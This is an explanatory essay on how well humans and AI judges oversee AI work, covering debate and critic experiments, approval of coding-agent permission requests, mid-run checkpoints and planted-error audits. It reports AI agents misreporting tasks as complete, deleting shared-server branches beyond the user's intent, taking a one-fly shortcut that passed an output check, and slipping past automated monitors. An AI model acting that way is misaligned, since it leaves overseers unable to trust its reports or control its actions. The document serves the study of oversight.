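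Elasky and colleagues tested when a critic helps, using AI models as judges. In one condition, a model attempted a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In the other, a critic also said whether it agreed with the answer and why. The table shows the gain in macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking in a reviewed set of correct verdicts.

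| Model answering and criticising | Judge | Gain from critic, in points | Checked without critic | Checked with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge kept checking for itself. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. These two factors changed together, so five pairs can't show which matters more. The first gain also depends on the instructions, falling to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

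Where the critic helped, it cut the share of wrong answers that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed how often they rejected right ones. A further round of argument had no measurable benefit, and judges reached the same verdict without it 94% to 99% of the time. An organisation could therefore start with a single independent critique, which costs less than a full debate. People may behave differently from these judges, but the fall in checking resembles that of the radiologists who searched less when an AI had already read the mammogram. A critique that points to a specific line or source at least gives a person something to check.

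### People working with a model that is usually right

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues had people answer difficult multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable AI model. With no special method, these participants did better than either the model alone or people alone. This influential early result made helping reviewers judge work they could not do themselves look easier than it was.

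Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed those conversations in *Confirmation bias*. On the factual questions, people who reached the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who reached a wrong one. In a second dataset, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Cross-examining the model therefore does not seem to explain the right answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

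A person can outscore the model without any skill at judging its answers, by answering the questions they know and copying the model on the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20 of 100 questions, and the model gets 70% right both on those 20 and on the other 80. The person gets 20 + 56 = 76 right, six more than the model alone. If a better model gets 95% right, the person gets 96, only one more than the model.

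The reanalysis doesn't prove that people did this. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, which would produce the same pattern. The number of messages was not linked to accuracy on the reading comprehension questions in Bowman's study.

To see what happens when people can't rely on their own knowledge, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four two-option questions. They first guessed alone, then chatted with GPT-3.5 and answered again, without internet access. The researchers told them that the model was usually right, and chose the questions so that its own answer was right on exactly three of the four.

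People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after chatting with the model. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by copying its answers.

Half the participants also read AI-written arguments for both options before the chat. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But they did clearly better on the questions the model had got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so the result needs to be replicated.

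Across both groups, people gave the right answer to 72 of the 192 questions on which the model was wrong, a catch rate of 37.5%. This rate overstates their ability to catch errors. In 20 of those 72 conversations, the model switched to supporting the right answer, so the person only had to agree. In 40, the person got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from what it told them, or both. The rest were mostly slips and lucky guesses. Looking for contradictions won't work on a model that is consistently wrong, and Wen and colleagues found that training on human ratings can make wrong answers more consistent.

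### When research makes people surer of a wrong answer

Recchia's second study let people use the web and gave them far more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions on similar topics. For each question, they recorded a first guess, read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of the freelancers also received a list of AI-written questions to look into.

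The list of suggested questions didn't help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Experts judged that only about 40% of the questions would steer a non-expert usefully, so a better list might do more. Another ten people, who did the research without seeing any AI answer, also scored 73%. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study, but with a group of ten this may reflect those two people's ability more than the effect of working without AI.

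After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when the answers were wrong. This also happened in a second wave of participants, who earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people grew more confident whenever they found support for anything in the AI's answer.

Suppose an answer about a contract dispute states four rules correctly but applies the fourth to a situation it doesn't cover. A non-expert looks up the rules, finds all four and feels reassured, although the mistake is in the step they didn't know how to check. Confirming the rules can't reveal that mistake. Searching for the strongest case for the other answer might, and reading both sides first is one way to prompt that search.

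The research was of some use, because confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. But when a reviewer reports spending 20 minutes verifying an answer and becoming more confident in it, that is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

### Two experiments in which debate helped

Carro and colleagues ran the most recent of these human experiments, published in October 2026. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, on technologies that most people know little about. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned such flights, and the false one was that it funded research and then gave up because the idea wasn't viable. Participants chose a statement, read three rounds of argument and chose again. They were not allowed to look anything up.

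The 92 people who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 improved their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The 80 who questioned a single consultant, which argued for either the true or the false statement, went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but their confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Right at first | 38 | 41 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
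| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Right at the end | 53 | 39 |

The debates evidently gave people some useful information, because random changes of mind can't easily explain the whole gain. The debate group started below 50%, with 54 people wrong and 38 right, so random changes would tend to improve its score. But 23 random changes would have included about 14 to the right answer and 9 to the wrong one, whereas the actual numbers were 19 and 4.

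It is less clear that they ended up better than a coin toss. With 53 right answers out of 92, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 67%. The final nine-point gap between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance in groups of this size. No outside experts checked the statements.

Rahman and colleagues found a larger and clearer difference. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, who judged claims about the disease in 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy changed it from 61.4% to 60.0%, leaving debate about ten points ahead.

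Most of that advantage came from people with mainstream views, whose accuracy fell from 63% to 56% with a consultant and rose from 64% to 71% with a debate. Sceptics improved under both methods, and the difference between the two could be due to chance. When the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, about half the judges switched to the wrong one. In a debate, an opponent could answer the bad argument.

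### Why debate wins in some experiments and not others

Much of the disagreement between these experiments comes from differences in how often the single AI adviser was wrong. Rahman's results allow a calculation because they report responses to right and wrong consultants separately. The figures for Recchia's first study follow from its overall accuracy and the 72 questions people got right despite the model.

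| | Adviser right | People right when adviser was right | People right when adviser was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia, first study | 75% | about 82% | 37.5% | 71% |
| Rahman, consultancy | 49% | 84% | 37% | 60% |

People in the two studies were almost equally good at accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. They scored 71% in the first study and 60% in the second, mainly because the adviser was right more often in the first.

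In a debate, the judge hears both sides whichever answer the model favours. A judge who doesn't know which answer that is should therefore be about as accurate when the model is wrong as when it is right. The next table uses Rahman's rates to estimate how the methods would compare for models of different quality.

| Model is right | Always accept its answer | Decide after one-sided advice | Decide after a debate |
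|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 61% | 70% |
| 75% | 75% | 72% | 70% |
| 95% | 95% | 82% | 70% |

When the adviser is right half the time, debate is the most accurate method by about ten points, as Rahman found. When the adviser is right 75% of the time, as in Recchia's studies, the three methods are close in accuracy. At 95%, accepting every answer is far more accurate than either kind of review. This is only a projection, since people would probably trust a 95% accurate model more than a random consultant. But it suggests that the two studies are compatible, and that neither kind of review would improve average accuracy with a very good model.

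Overall accuracy doesn't show how many errors a reviewer catches, though. On the same figures, a judge catches about 70% of wrong answers after a debate and 37% after one-sided advice, but also rejects 30% of right answers after a debate, compared with 16%. If an error could injure someone and a second look takes little effort, debate may well be the better choice even where overall accuracy is equal. Recchia's participants also did better on the model's mistakes when they had read both sides.

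People's prior beliefs also matter. In Carro's debate group, those who started with a false general belief about the technology rose from 20% to 44%, while those with a true one rose from 62% to 70%. Probably few of them had strong feelings about supersonic aircraft, so a good argument could move them. Recchia's participants had been told, correctly, that the model was usually right, so they had a sensible reason to agree with it. People judging a debate between two copies of one model can't simply defer to the AI, because the copies disagree.

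The third difference is what the judge can look up. Debate has done best in experiments where the debaters could quote a text that the judge had not read. Rahman and colleagues mention one such experiment in which non-experts reached 88% on difficult reading questions. As Elasky and colleagues point out, debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the whole text, so some of the advantage comes from the debaters finding the relevant passage. Rahman's debaters could cite sources, whereas Carro's participants had to take the facts on trust, which may be one reason they scored lower. Access to evidence isn't enough by itself, however, since Recchia's freelancers had the whole web.

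For a law firm or a hospital, this suggests giving debaters or critics access to the documents and requiring exact quotations that the reviewer can find in the original. This helps when the dispute is about what a document contains, but less when both sides agree on the contents and disagree about what follows from them.

### What 57.6% would mean in practice

An accuracy of 57.6% is a real improvement on 41.3%, but it is still a poor basis for a decision, because a coin toss between two answers is right 50% of the time. If an AI system got 50 of 1,000 such questions wrong, replacing all its answers with the verdicts of judges who are right 57.6% of the time would raise the number of wrong answers to 424.

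Judges' verdicts do less harm if the organisation uses them only to choose which answers an expert should examine. Each judge reads a debate without knowing which answer the AI gave, and the question goes to an expert whenever the judge and the AI disagree. The table assumes that judges are equally accurate whether the AI is right or wrong.

| Judge's accuracy | Questions sent to the expert | AI errors among them | AI errors in a random sample of that size |
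|---|---|---|---|
| 57.6% | 432 | 29 | 22 |
| 70.1% | 319 | 35 | 16 |
| 90% | 140 | 45 | 7 |

At 57.6%, the expert has to examine 432 answers to find 29 errors, only seven more errors than a random selection of 432 would turn up. At Rahman's 70.1%, the judges do much better than random selection, but the expert still has to examine nearly a third of the answers. An organisation with that much expert time might do better to have its experts review the riskiest answers directly.

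Several judges can do better than one. When Carro and colleagues grouped participants in threes and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups were right 65.3% of the time after a debate. The researchers formed these groups afterwards from people who had read the same debate, so this has not yet been shown with a real panel. Discussing the question with others after the debate didn't help. Participants who did so were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Three reviewers should therefore record their verdicts separately before anyone compares them.

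After participants read a debate, their confidence was also some guide to their accuracy. Those who put their confidence at 85 or more were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for the whole group. They made up only 28% of the group, so an organisation that relied only on them would need another way to check nearly three-quarters of its questions. It also couldn't apply this rule to reviewers who hear only one side, because Carro's consultancy group became much more confident while its accuracy fell slightly.

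## Reviewing the work of AI agents

Someone who reviews an AI agent's work may be looking at the result of a long chain of decisions, most of them made unobserved, whereas the judge in a debate has one answer to accept or reject. If each of 40 steps is 99% likely to be right and the mistakes are independent, the whole chain is right only about 67% of the time. Agents repair some of their own mistakes, so the true figure may be higher. But when a step starts from a wrong file, that step and the ones after it usually run without an error message.

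AI agents can report a task as complete when parts are missing or broken. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 41% said they often encounter this.

Some actions take effect before anyone can review them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the company's coding agent to "clean up old branches", or separate lines of work in a code project. The agent began deleting branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A lawyer can correct a draft brief before filing it, but a reviewer who reads the agent's log after a deletion is too late to prevent it and can only learn which branches were deleted.

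### Auditing after the run

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests whether agents can do ordinary research tasks in a way biologists would accept. It compares auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it during the run, and steering, which means setting the agent's instructions and limits beforehand.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The scientists expected it to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. Its output file was tidy and the numbers fell within the permitted margin, so the agent would have passed a check of the output alone. When the team went through the agent's steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. Ryo, the lead researcher, called the result "numerically right but methodologically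 wrong". The numbers were within the margin because that fly's speeds happened to be close to the group average.

Suppose four flies speed up by 1, 3, 4 and 8 millimetres per second when the light comes on. The average increase is 4, and an agent that looks only at the third fly also reports 4. If it does the same with the next group of flies, it could easily report 8 when the average is 4.

The audit found the mistake, but only after the run was over, and it required reading the agent's records, which can be long even for a small job. Passi and Singh mention a system of five agents that had to name the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which is about half an hour's reading for an answer of two city names. Checking takes less time when the evidence is part of the output. If the scientists had required a table with one row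 per fly, they would have seen a single row, or the same row repeated.

### Monitoring during the run

Another task was to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air in each video frame. Ryo checked this kind of analysis with a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines move together, something has gone wrong, and a scientist can stop the agent before it labels thousands of frames.

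Some mistakes don't show in the plot. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by a frame. The code still runs and the lines still alternate. If a leg stays up or down for ten frames at a time, one label in ten will be wrong. To catch this, a reviewer has to compare a few labels with the video at moments when a leg lifts off.

Making mistakes this easy to see may mean using less information. Ryo could check a simple speed cutoff by looking at the graph, whereas a trained classifier could use more information, such as the fly's posture, but would be harder to follow. The example shows what a useful warning sign looks like, but because the team usually examined runs afterwards instead of watching them live, it doesn't show how often a person would notice one while an agent is working at full speed.

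### Steering before the run

Members of the laboratory also argued over how much of the method to put in the agent's instructions. A minimal prompt gave the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made code for reading the data.

In this one small experiment, the minimal prompt let the scientists see which assumptions the agent made by itself, but the agent did slightly worse with it. The maximal prompt took more work to write and, to Ryo's surprise, made the agent process more text, which raised the cost of the run. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that so much help would "smuggle a solution" into the test. The team might then overestimate how well the agent would do for a scientist who wrote a shorter prompt.

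That worry matters less to an organisation that just wants the work done properly. For it, the hard part is knowing what to specify. The instruction "Average each fly separately first" is easy to write after an audit has found the one-fly shortcut, but few people would think of it beforehand.

### What an approval rate can tell you

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic first reported that users of Claude Code approve 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% and reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Users may find it easier to judge a plan, which describes the task they had in mind, than a single line of code.

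A high approval rate alone doesn't show that reviewers are careless, because most requests are probably harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, five of them harmful. A perfect reviewer approves 99.5%, and someone who approves everything approves 100%. Someone who rejects 30 requests at random approves 97% and will probably miss all five harmful ones.

Developers also have reasons to approve some requests quickly. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 107 practitioners. Of these, 98.1% were more willing to let an agent read files than to grant it other permissions, and 76.6% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This is a sensible way to divide attention, but a third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth approved requests by default.

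As users gain experience with Claude Code, they let it run without approvals more often but also interrupt it more. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from about 5% of work steps to 9%. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the figures don't show how many mistakes those users failed to interrupt.

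Even careful review of the finished code can miss damage done by an agent, because a command can delete data without leaving any trace in the code. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 20% of all respondents said they logged or audited what their agents did.

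### Planting dangerous commands

To test how well people check permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if a tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which an AI model decides whether to block an action, stopped 937 (89%) of the same commands.

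The testers refused only six (about 5%) of the 116 commands that the automated check let through. Using both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the automated check alone. An organisation that adds a person behind such a check would be too optimistic if it assumed that the person would catch even 13.6% of the remaining commands.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose database is at stake. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its product does well, and it doesn't say how often the testers refused harmless commands. An earlier version of the automated check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses the company examined, the check had flagged the danger but wrongly classed it as something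 the user had agreed to. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Does overseeing an agent make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more material than a person can follow and keeps asking for approval, so the person stops reading closely. Because they intervene less, they lose track of what the agent is doing. Over months they also do less of the underlying work and lose the skill to judge it. If the developer treats approvals as a sign of success when training the next version, the agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed reports that are even harder to review critically.

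Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as its plan unfolds. They also doubt that better explanations would be enough, because tired people don't read explanations closely either.

Testers in Anthropic's experiment went from catching 17% of dangerous commands to catching 5%, which fits the part of the argument about fatigue. But they let through about 83% even early on, before 50 requests could have tired them. Most of the failure must have some other cause that rest breaks wouldn't fix, such as not understanding the command or not expecting a dangerous one. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is thinner. Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiment of their own, and some of the work they cite concerns essay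 writing or people's own reports of losing concentration.

### Stopping only at consequential actions

The obvious remedy is to ask for approval less often. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those in its own project without a check, because developers can reverse such edits. An automated check examines most other actions. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend limiting what an agent may do unasked and requiring human approval for consequential steps. They don't object to letting routine actions pass, but they doubt whether the person will be in a fit state to judge the requests that remain.

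*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry each supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

| Who decides | Requests per person | Actions beyond the task blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 18 | 59.6% |
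| An AI model passes routine actions and the person decides the rest | 10 | 53.9% |
| The person sets rules beforehand: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | about 40% |

Letting a model approve the routine actions removed 44% of the requests, but people weren't more careful with those that remained. They approved 46% of the actions beyond the task, compared with 40% when people decided everything, a difference that could be chance in groups this small. The session took about 11 minutes, so perhaps nobody was tired enough to benefit from having fewer requests. Yan's model also referred all seven actions beyond the task to the person, and a model in everyday use would miss some.

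Setting rules beforehand worked worst, mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved what the assistant asked to do. Some of those approvals were reasonable. For example, nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which was outside the task but might well have been welcome.

This evidence supports letting routine actions pass and reserving human attention for those that can't be reversed. That protects databases and bank accounts, but it does much less for the quality of the work, because an agent can ruin an analysis with a harmless-looking edit to a file in its own folder.

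### A 40-step analysis that goes wrong at step 6

Suppose a hospital asks an agent whether a new programme of home visits reduces readmissions. The file covers 1,000 patients, half of them in the programme, and includes answers to a satisfaction questionnaire that the analysis doesn't need. At step 6, the agent drops every row with a missing value. This is a common way to clean data and often does no harm, but here it removes everyone who didn't complete the questionnaire. Nurses collect the programme's questionnaires on the last home visit, which readmitted patients often miss. The other patients get theirs by post, and readmission doesn't affect whether they reply.

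| | Programme | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients before step 6 | 500 | 500 |
| Readmitted | 100 (20%) | 100 (20%) |
| Patients after step 6 | 400 | 400 |
| Readmitted | 40 (10%) | 80 (20%) |

The agent carries out the other 39 steps correctly and reports that the programme halves readmissions, when in fact it makes no difference.

| Checkpoint | What the reviewer sees | Does it reveal the mistake? |
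|---|---|---|
| Plan, before step 1 | "Clean the data, then compare readmission rates" | Only if the reviewer asks about missing values |
| Permission request at step 6 | A cleaning script that runs in the project folder | Probably not |
| Row count after step 6 | 1,000 rows before, 800 after | Yes, if the reviewer asks which rows went |
| Chart at step 20 | Two bars, at 10% and 20% | No |
| Final report at step 40 | 400 patients in each group and a clear result | Only if the reviewer remembers that there were 500 |
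| Fresh calculation from the original file | 20% in both groups | Yes |

The row count is the best place to stop and check the agent's work. Checking it takes a few seconds, and the hospital could have the software pause whenever a step removes more than, say, 1% of the rows. The reviewer would then find that the number of readmissions had fallen from 200 to 120. If the agent had filled the gaps with guesses instead of dropping rows, the row count would have stayed at 1,000, so the hospital should also recalculate its main result from the original file. Rerunning the analysis might help too, since errors tend to become less consistent over long runs, but an agent that always drops incomplete rows will repeat the mistake.

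In a small survey for *Hedwig* (2026), a proposal for adjusting how often coding agents ask for input, 11 of 21 developers, all experienced users, preferred checkpoints at milestones. Thirteen of the 21 worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and such a bug could pass at a milestone like the chart at step 20.

Checking an agent's work partway through can also save time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise simulated agents on tasks of 8 to 16 steps. They chose when to schedule checks by weighing the time a check takes against the time needed to find a mistake and redo the work. Compared with checking only at the end, this cut the average time by 13.5%. It saved about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but took 4.5% longer when the mistake came late. In the hospital's case, a reviewer who catches the mistake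 right after step 6 has one step to repeat, instead of the 35 they would have to repeat if they caught it at the end.

Zhou and colleagues' method assumes that once a person approves a step, everything before it is right. If a reviewer approved the hospital's chart at step 20, that approval would also cover the missing rows, and a colleague who later doubted the result would start looking for the error at step 21.

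## Testing the review step and calculating what gets through

A hospital that plants errors in its discharge letters to measure its reviewers' catch rate should choose errors like the ones the AI makes. If 30% of the AI's errors in earlier testing were omissions, about 30% of the planted errors should be omissions too. The hospital should mix the altered letters with correct ones in the ordinary queue, at close to the AI's real error rate, because reviewers tend to catch a larger share of errors when errors are common.

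Where the task allows it, reviewers should record their own judgement before they see the AI's output and again afterwards. If a pharmacist writes down the right dose but then accepts a wrong one in the AI's letter, the letter swayed them, and a better reference book would not have helped. A better reference book might have helped if the pharmacist's first answer was also wrong.

Someone outside the review team also has to audit a random sample of finished letters, because planted errors only test for the kinds of mistakes that someone thought to plant. The auditor needs more information than the reviewer had. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes such an audit in SNAP, the American programme that helps low-income households buy food. Each month, state auditors draw a random sample of cases, interview the households again and collect new information,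 so they can find income from a job that the applicant never mentioned, which nobody could find by rereading the file.

*Counting the Bandages* recommends also auditing work that people did without AI, and not telling the auditors which work is which. Unaided staff make mistakes too, and the hospital needs to know whether the AI and its reviewer let through more or fewer than they do.

### Hiding tests in ordinary work

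The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory in Texas, has secretly tested its staff since 2015. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) describes how it gives mock cases to examiners who compare fired bullets and cartridge cases. A separate quality division submits about one a month, roughly 5% of the firearms section's usual output. The division's staff know which gun fired each bullet, and they copy police packaging. They often mark the bullets with ultraviolet ink, which the examiners can't see, to check the answers later. They also keep the mock evidence out of the national ballistics database. A hospital would similarly need a list of its altered letters and a way to stop them from reaching patients.

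*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the centre does the same in five other sections, including toxicology and fingerprints.

In 51 mock cases, the firearms examiners made no false matches or false exclusions. But they answered "inconclusive" in 225 of 558 comparisons, and the laboratory accepted this as a sound answer for poor evidence. An organisation should decide before a test how to score a reviewer who says "not sure". If that answer sends the letter to a colleague, it should probably count as a flag. *Human review*, audit guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, calls for a written test plan that sets the sample size and the acceptable error rate. It also suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information.

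### Twelve experts and 26 planted errors

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) followed much of this procedure. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's rating and reasons for each of the 120 items, scored how far they agreed, and could change their own rating. The researchers had altered 34 of the AI's ratings by at least two points. They told the participants that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had altered its ratings.

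The researchers later dropped eight of the altered ratings because the right answer was unclear or experts couldn't have spotted the mistake from the video alone. The table compares the experts' 312 judgements of the remaining 26 with their judgements of 80 AI ratings that were within a point of the right answer. "Objected" means that an expert scored their agreement with a rating at 1 or 2 out of 5.

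| AI rating | Experts objected | Experts changed their own rating |
|---|---|---|
| Altered | 44% | 21% |
| Correct | 10% | 17% |

The catch rate was therefore 44% and the false-alarm rate 10%, which gives a d′ of about 1.1, compared with 2 for the reviewers in Wixted's example. Experts caught larger errors more often, objecting to 29% of the ratings the researchers had moved by two points, 41% of those moved by three and 55% of those moved by four.

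Experts often recognised that the AI's rating was wrong without changing their own. That did no harm here, because they had already recorded a rating and had good reason to keep it if they thought the AI was wrong. In a hospital where the AI's letter goes out unless someone edits it, a pharmacist who doubts a wrong dose but changes nothing lets the error through. The hospital should therefore score the letter that would reach the patient as well as the reviewer's opinion of it.

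A study by Biro and colleagues did score the final text. In the study, 20 primary care doctors each handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal with the errors adequately, which implies a catch rate of 25% to 35%. Medical Economics reports that all but one of the doctors sent at least one reply containing an error.

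The 44% in *EduPanel* should not be applied to other work, because the researchers had altered more than a quarter of the ratings and people tend to object less when errors are rare. A single researcher also decided what the right answers were after seeing the AI's comments. This probably made little difference to the result, because the experts' agreement scores separated altered from correct ratings about equally well when the researchers used the experts' own blind ratings as the standard instead.

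### What the rates mean for 10,000 outputs

If reviewers did as well as these experts on 10,000 outputs, of which 2% were wrong, they would catch 88 of the 200 errors and miss 112, an escape rate of 1.12%. They would also flag 980 of the 9,800 correct outputs, so only 88 of their 1,068 flags, or about one in twelve, would mark actual errors. If each flag took ten minutes to settle, reviewers would spend 178 hours on them, or about two hours for each error found.

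| Error rate | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs flagged | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 440 | 560 | 900 | 1 in 3 |
| 2% | 88 | 112 | 980 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.5% | 22 | 28 | 995 | 1 in 46 |

The reviewers are equally good in every row, but as errors become rarer, false alarms make up more of the flags. *To Err Is Human* (2025), by contrast, used an AI checker on published AI papers, where real mistakes were common (at least 263 in 60 papers). The checker found only 60% of the mistakes that the researchers had planted, but because real mistakes were common, its flags were likely to be right, and people confirmed 83% of those on unaltered papers.

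The table assumes that reviewers flag outputs just as readily when errors are rare, which they probably don't. If the same reviewers flagged only 2% of correct outputs and their d′ stayed at 1.1, their catch rate would fall to about 18%. At a 2% error rate, they would catch 36 errors, miss 164 and flag 196 correct outputs. About one flag in six would mark a real error, so a manager who looked only at the flags would think the reviewers had improved.

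### Adding a second reviewer

Suppose a second reviewer with the same rates also checks all 10,000 outputs, and either reviewer can flag an output. If they miss errors independently, both miss 0.56 × 0.56, or about 31%, of the 200 errors. That leaves 63 escapes instead of 112, but false alarms nearly double. If they miss exactly the same errors, there are still 112 escapes.

Most pairs of reviewers probably fall somewhere between these extremes, because some errors are hard for everyone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out a formula from the software researchers Eckhardt and Lee, which applies equally to two reviewers:

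P(both miss) = average miss rate of A × average miss rate of B + covariance

The covariance is positive when A and B tend to miss the same errors. If each reviewer misses 100 easy errors 20% of the time and 100 hard ones 92% of the time, the average miss rate is still 56%. But 4% of the easy errors and about 85% of the hard ones get past both reviewers, for a total of about 89 errors. This can happen even if the reviewers never talk to each other and share no habits.

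| Arrangement | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 88 | 112 | 980 |
| Either can flag, unrelated misses | 137 | 63 | 1,862 |
| Either can flag, some errors hard for both | 111 | 89 | 1,862 |
| Either can flag, identical judgements | 88 | 112 | 980 |
| Both must flag, unrelated misses | 39 | 161 | 98 |

In the last row, the organisation uses the second reviewer to confirm the first one's flags. This removes nine-tenths of the false alarms but also more than half of the catches.

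People do miss the same things. Ghanem cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. In Dong's study, one video wrongly placed the copying of DNA in a stage of cell division called prophase I. The AI noticed the mistake, but all 12 experts accepted the claim as essentially correct when they watched the video without the AI. Using 12 of these experts instead of ten would not have helped, but including a biologist might have.

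AI reviewers can miss the same errors too. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) tested five models on 150 code changes, and in 19 of them no model found anything. But in Litvak's test on psychology papers, the systems' combined comments identified many more errors than any single system's.

An organisation can measure how much two reviewers' misses overlap by giving both the same planted errors and keeping their verdicts separate. If each misses 56 of 100, about 31 shared misses would suggest independence. If they share 44, the ratio of actual to expected shared misses is 1.4, and the second reviewer catches fewer of the errors the first missed than multiplying their miss rates would suggest.

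### How many planted errors and audits are enough

If reviewers catch 44 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 35% to 54%. At those rates, between 92 and 131 of the 200 errors in the example would escape. Halving the width of the range takes about four times as many planted errors.

| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11 | 27% to 63% |
| 100 | 44 | 35% to 54% |
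| 400 | 176 | 39% to 49% |

Planting errors at a realistic rate is slow. A hospital that sends 1,000 letters a month and adds 20 altered ones needs five months to plant 100 errors. If the AI already gets 2% of letters wrong, the reviewers will also see about twice as many errors as usual. That may make them more attentive, as Becker's probe trials did, so their catch rate could fall after the test ends.

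If five reviewers share the 100 errors, each gets 20. A reviewer who catches nine of them could have a true catch rate anywhere from 26% to 66%, so the hospital can use the test to judge the team but not to rank its members.

These intervals also assume that the judgements are independent. Dong's 312 judgements concerned only 26 errors, and a few unusually obvious errors could have raised the total. *Counting the Bandages* simulated studies in which 16 workers did 15 tasks each. When the analysis treated the 240 tasks as independent, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% of the time.

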